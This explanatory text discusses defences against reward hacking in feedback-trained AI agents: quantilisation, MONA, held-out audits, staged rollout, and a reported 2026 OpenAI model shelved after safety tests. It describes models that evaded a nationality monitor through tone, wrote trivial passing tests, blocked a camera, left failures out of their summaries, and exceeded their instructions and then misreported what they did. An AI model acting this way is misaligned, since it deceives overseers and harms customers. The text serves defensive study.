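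In the earlier example, 90% of high-scoring drafts are good, but only 40% of those in the top 1% are. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 sends good drafts 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85% of the time, compared with 66% for picking the highest-scoring of 64. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser would choose only from the flawed top 1%, and its rate would fall to 40%. The bound doesn't help the shop find the right q, and a cautiously large q gives up improvement when the reward is reliable.

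Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when quantilization's guarantee holds. The guarantee allows the reward to overstate an action's value by any amount, but requires a limit on how far the reward understates it. It also requires the ordinary policy to be adequate in whatever the reward leaves out. If the reward can understate an action's value without limit, only imitating the ordinary policy has a guarantee. If the limit is instead on how far the reward can overstate the value, either imitation or full optimisation has the best guarantee.

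Carey then tested quantilisers that learned from human play on three tasks. One task rewarded a simulated robot for how far it leaned forward, though it was meant to hop forward without falling. In another, a pinball player could gain points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers beat full optimisation in all three tasks, but clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. The quantilisers only approximated the rule in the theorem because they had to learn the best play from a limited set of recordings.

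Quantilising is also harder on long tasks. If the shop's agent quantilised each of its 30 steps separately with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence could become 10³⁰ times as likely, so the safeguard would give no protection. To keep the factor at 10, the program has to generate and rank whole runs. It can do this in a copy of a file system, but not in a real exchange with a customer, because it can't try 100 approaches on the same customer.

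### Approval before the outcome is known

Agents can also exploit a reward over several steps. Suppose the shop's agent writes a summary of each case, and the supervisor later uses it to judge the final reply. If the agent leaves an unpaid refund out of the summary, the reply may get a better rating. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses that rating to reinforce the earlier step too, which makes the omission more likely.

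Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to prevent this. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each step only on

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where s_i is the situation at step i and a_i is the agent's action. The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. No later reward affects the step, so the agent gains nothing by preparing a deception that will pay off afterwards. It can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful.

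Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same feedback for both.

| Task | What ordinary training taught | Result with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | To write correct but trivial tests that a poor program would pass | Lower reward in training, but better programs according to separate tests |
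| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the new text | To hide the nationality in the tone of the text | Roughly the best decisions possible without using nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | To block the camera and push in two boxes | One box, without blocking the camera |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model. The researchers set up the loan task so that the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. A second model looked for mentions of nationality and penalised them. The ordinarily trained model avoided these penalties by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's decisions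 became much worse, while the MONA model's decisions hardly changed.

These experiments had only two steps and rewarded the harmful strategy by design. The programming model was also initially instructed to write incorrect solutions, so that it had something to learn. The monitor may not have caused the hiding of nationality. In one run, a model hid it even though the researchers had accidentally rewarded mentioning it, probably because the model already tended not to mention such things. The comparison of the two training methods is still sound, because both used the same feedback.

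Agents trained with MONA don't learn strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts but proved brilliant. An overseer would have rated the move poorly in advance, so training with MONA would probably not have produced it. Performance also depends on the quality of the approval. When the researchers made the approval less accurate in the grid world, the agent had to consider more of the later rewards to do the task well, but considering too many brought back the camera trick.

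MONA's protection also disappears if approval depends on what happens after the agent acts. In one test, a fixed copy of the model made the decision on a rewritten loan application, and the agent's approval score was based on the result. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of the text, and nationality affected decisions again. MONA therefore conflicts with methods that wait for a ticket's outcome. A customer who comes back because her refund never arrived provides valuable evidence, but rewarding earlier steps according to such outcomes restores the incentive that MONA removes. Farquhar and colleagues cite one proposal against flattery that does the opposite, showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge.

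MONA doesn't prevent a deception that needs only one step, such as flattering a customer or adding the false note about finance. A shop with 1,000 tickets a month, each taking 30 steps, would also need 30,000 approvals a month, so in practice an AI judge would have to give most of them. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems unless even rare, well-hidden failures would be unacceptable. Otherwise, they advise more monitoring first.

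### Checks that stay out of training

Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the failures that remain are the ones the monitor can't detect. This is a good reason to keep some audited tickets out of training. The audit that corrects for silent customers can also measure the agent's real quality, as long as its results never become part of the reward.

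An audit sample also stops being a fair measure of an agent's quality once it has been used to choose between versions. Suppose the shop has 20 versions of its agent that all handle 70% of tickets well, and a reviewer checks 100 tickets from each. By chance alone, the version with the best result will appear to handle about 79% well. If the shop releases that version, it needs a fresh sample to find out how well the agent really performs.

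Researchers have rarely tested this practice in a company, but many of their experiments depend on it. They used separate tests to find that ordinary training had produced poor programs, and an answer key to detect the collapse in the mathematics experiment while the reward was still rising. The experiment with known answers, however, used them during training. A company that wants both benefits has to use some of its audited tickets to anchor the reward and keep the rest for measurement.

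A small audit can easily miss rare problems. If the shop checks 100 random tickets, it has a 63% chance of seeing at least one with a fault that affects 1% of tickets, but only a 10% chance if the fault affects 0.1%. Its estimate of overall quality has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Checking more of the large refunds and highest-scoring drafts helps, but only with faults that the shop expects to find there.

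Some outcomes can be checked without a reviewer. If the agent reports paying a refund, the shop can look for the payment in its bank records. The agent must not be able to edit those records or choose which ones the shop examines. The camera experiment shows why, since the agent could earn twice the reward once it had blocked the only view of the hole. Bank records are harder to fake than a supervisor's rating, but they cover much less. They can't show whether the customer was entitled to the refund.

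### Releasing and withdrawing updates

An agent that learns from live use changes while people depend on it, so the operator has to decide how quickly new versions replace old ones. Suppose the shop gives a new version 5% of its 1,000 monthly tickets, and the version makes a serious mistake in 1% of the tickets it handles. It would make about one such mistake every two months, compared with ten a month if it handled every ticket. The slow release limits the damage, but there is a 60% chance that the first month contains no serious mistake, so the shop could easily conclude that the version is safe. The shop could test it sooner with planted cases, such as a false refund claim.

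Waiting also slows improvement. If the shop held every update, including fixes for known faults, until it had 30 days of outcomes, it could release about 12 a year, whereas Cursor can release several in a day. A reasonable compromise is to add a new rule to the agent's instructions immediately and delay changes to its weights.

*Rollback* means restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and is useful when a fault appears after release. If the agent keeps notes, restoring the model alone is not enough, because the old model would still read the new notes, which might list the split refund as a recommended procedure. The shop therefore has to save the weights, notes and instructions together. It should also remove feedback on the faulty version from the training data, or at least review it, since the next round of training could otherwise reintroduce the fault. Rollback also cannot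 undo promises the agent has already sent to customers.

These measures are based on common sense and incidents at AI companies, not controlled trials. Nobody knows, for instance, how much harm a 5% release prevents compared with a 20% one. The measures are useful against unexpected faults because they don't depend on knowing how the reward is flawed.

### Doubts that can block a release

OpenAI released its GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts. In September 2026, however, it scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns that researchers had raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story. OpenAI had expected to put the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent, where it would handle more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels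 new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

*OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) reports that, in tests, the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done. In the shop, the first fault resembles evading a refund limit, and the second resembles leaving a failed refund out of a report. A customer who was happy with the result might reward either one. OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the model and said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

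For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had already described an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use, along with monitoring of everything the model did, including its written reasoning. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, presents alignment tests, isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring as successive layers of defence. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, so its next flagship model followed within weeks of the cancelled date.

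The decision is evidence that a company under commercial pressure can act on its testers' doubts. It is much weaker evidence about how well such tests work, because nobody knows how the shelved model would have behaved in use, or how many faults the tests missed in the models that passed. The reports also don't link the behaviour to training on users' reactions.

A small operator can copy the procedure more easily than the tests. Before each update, the shop could decide which results would block the release, such as a single invented payment date in 50 planted tickets. It could also let any supervisor delay the release by describing a reply that worries her, even if the approval rate has gone up. This will sometimes delay a good version because of one odd reply.
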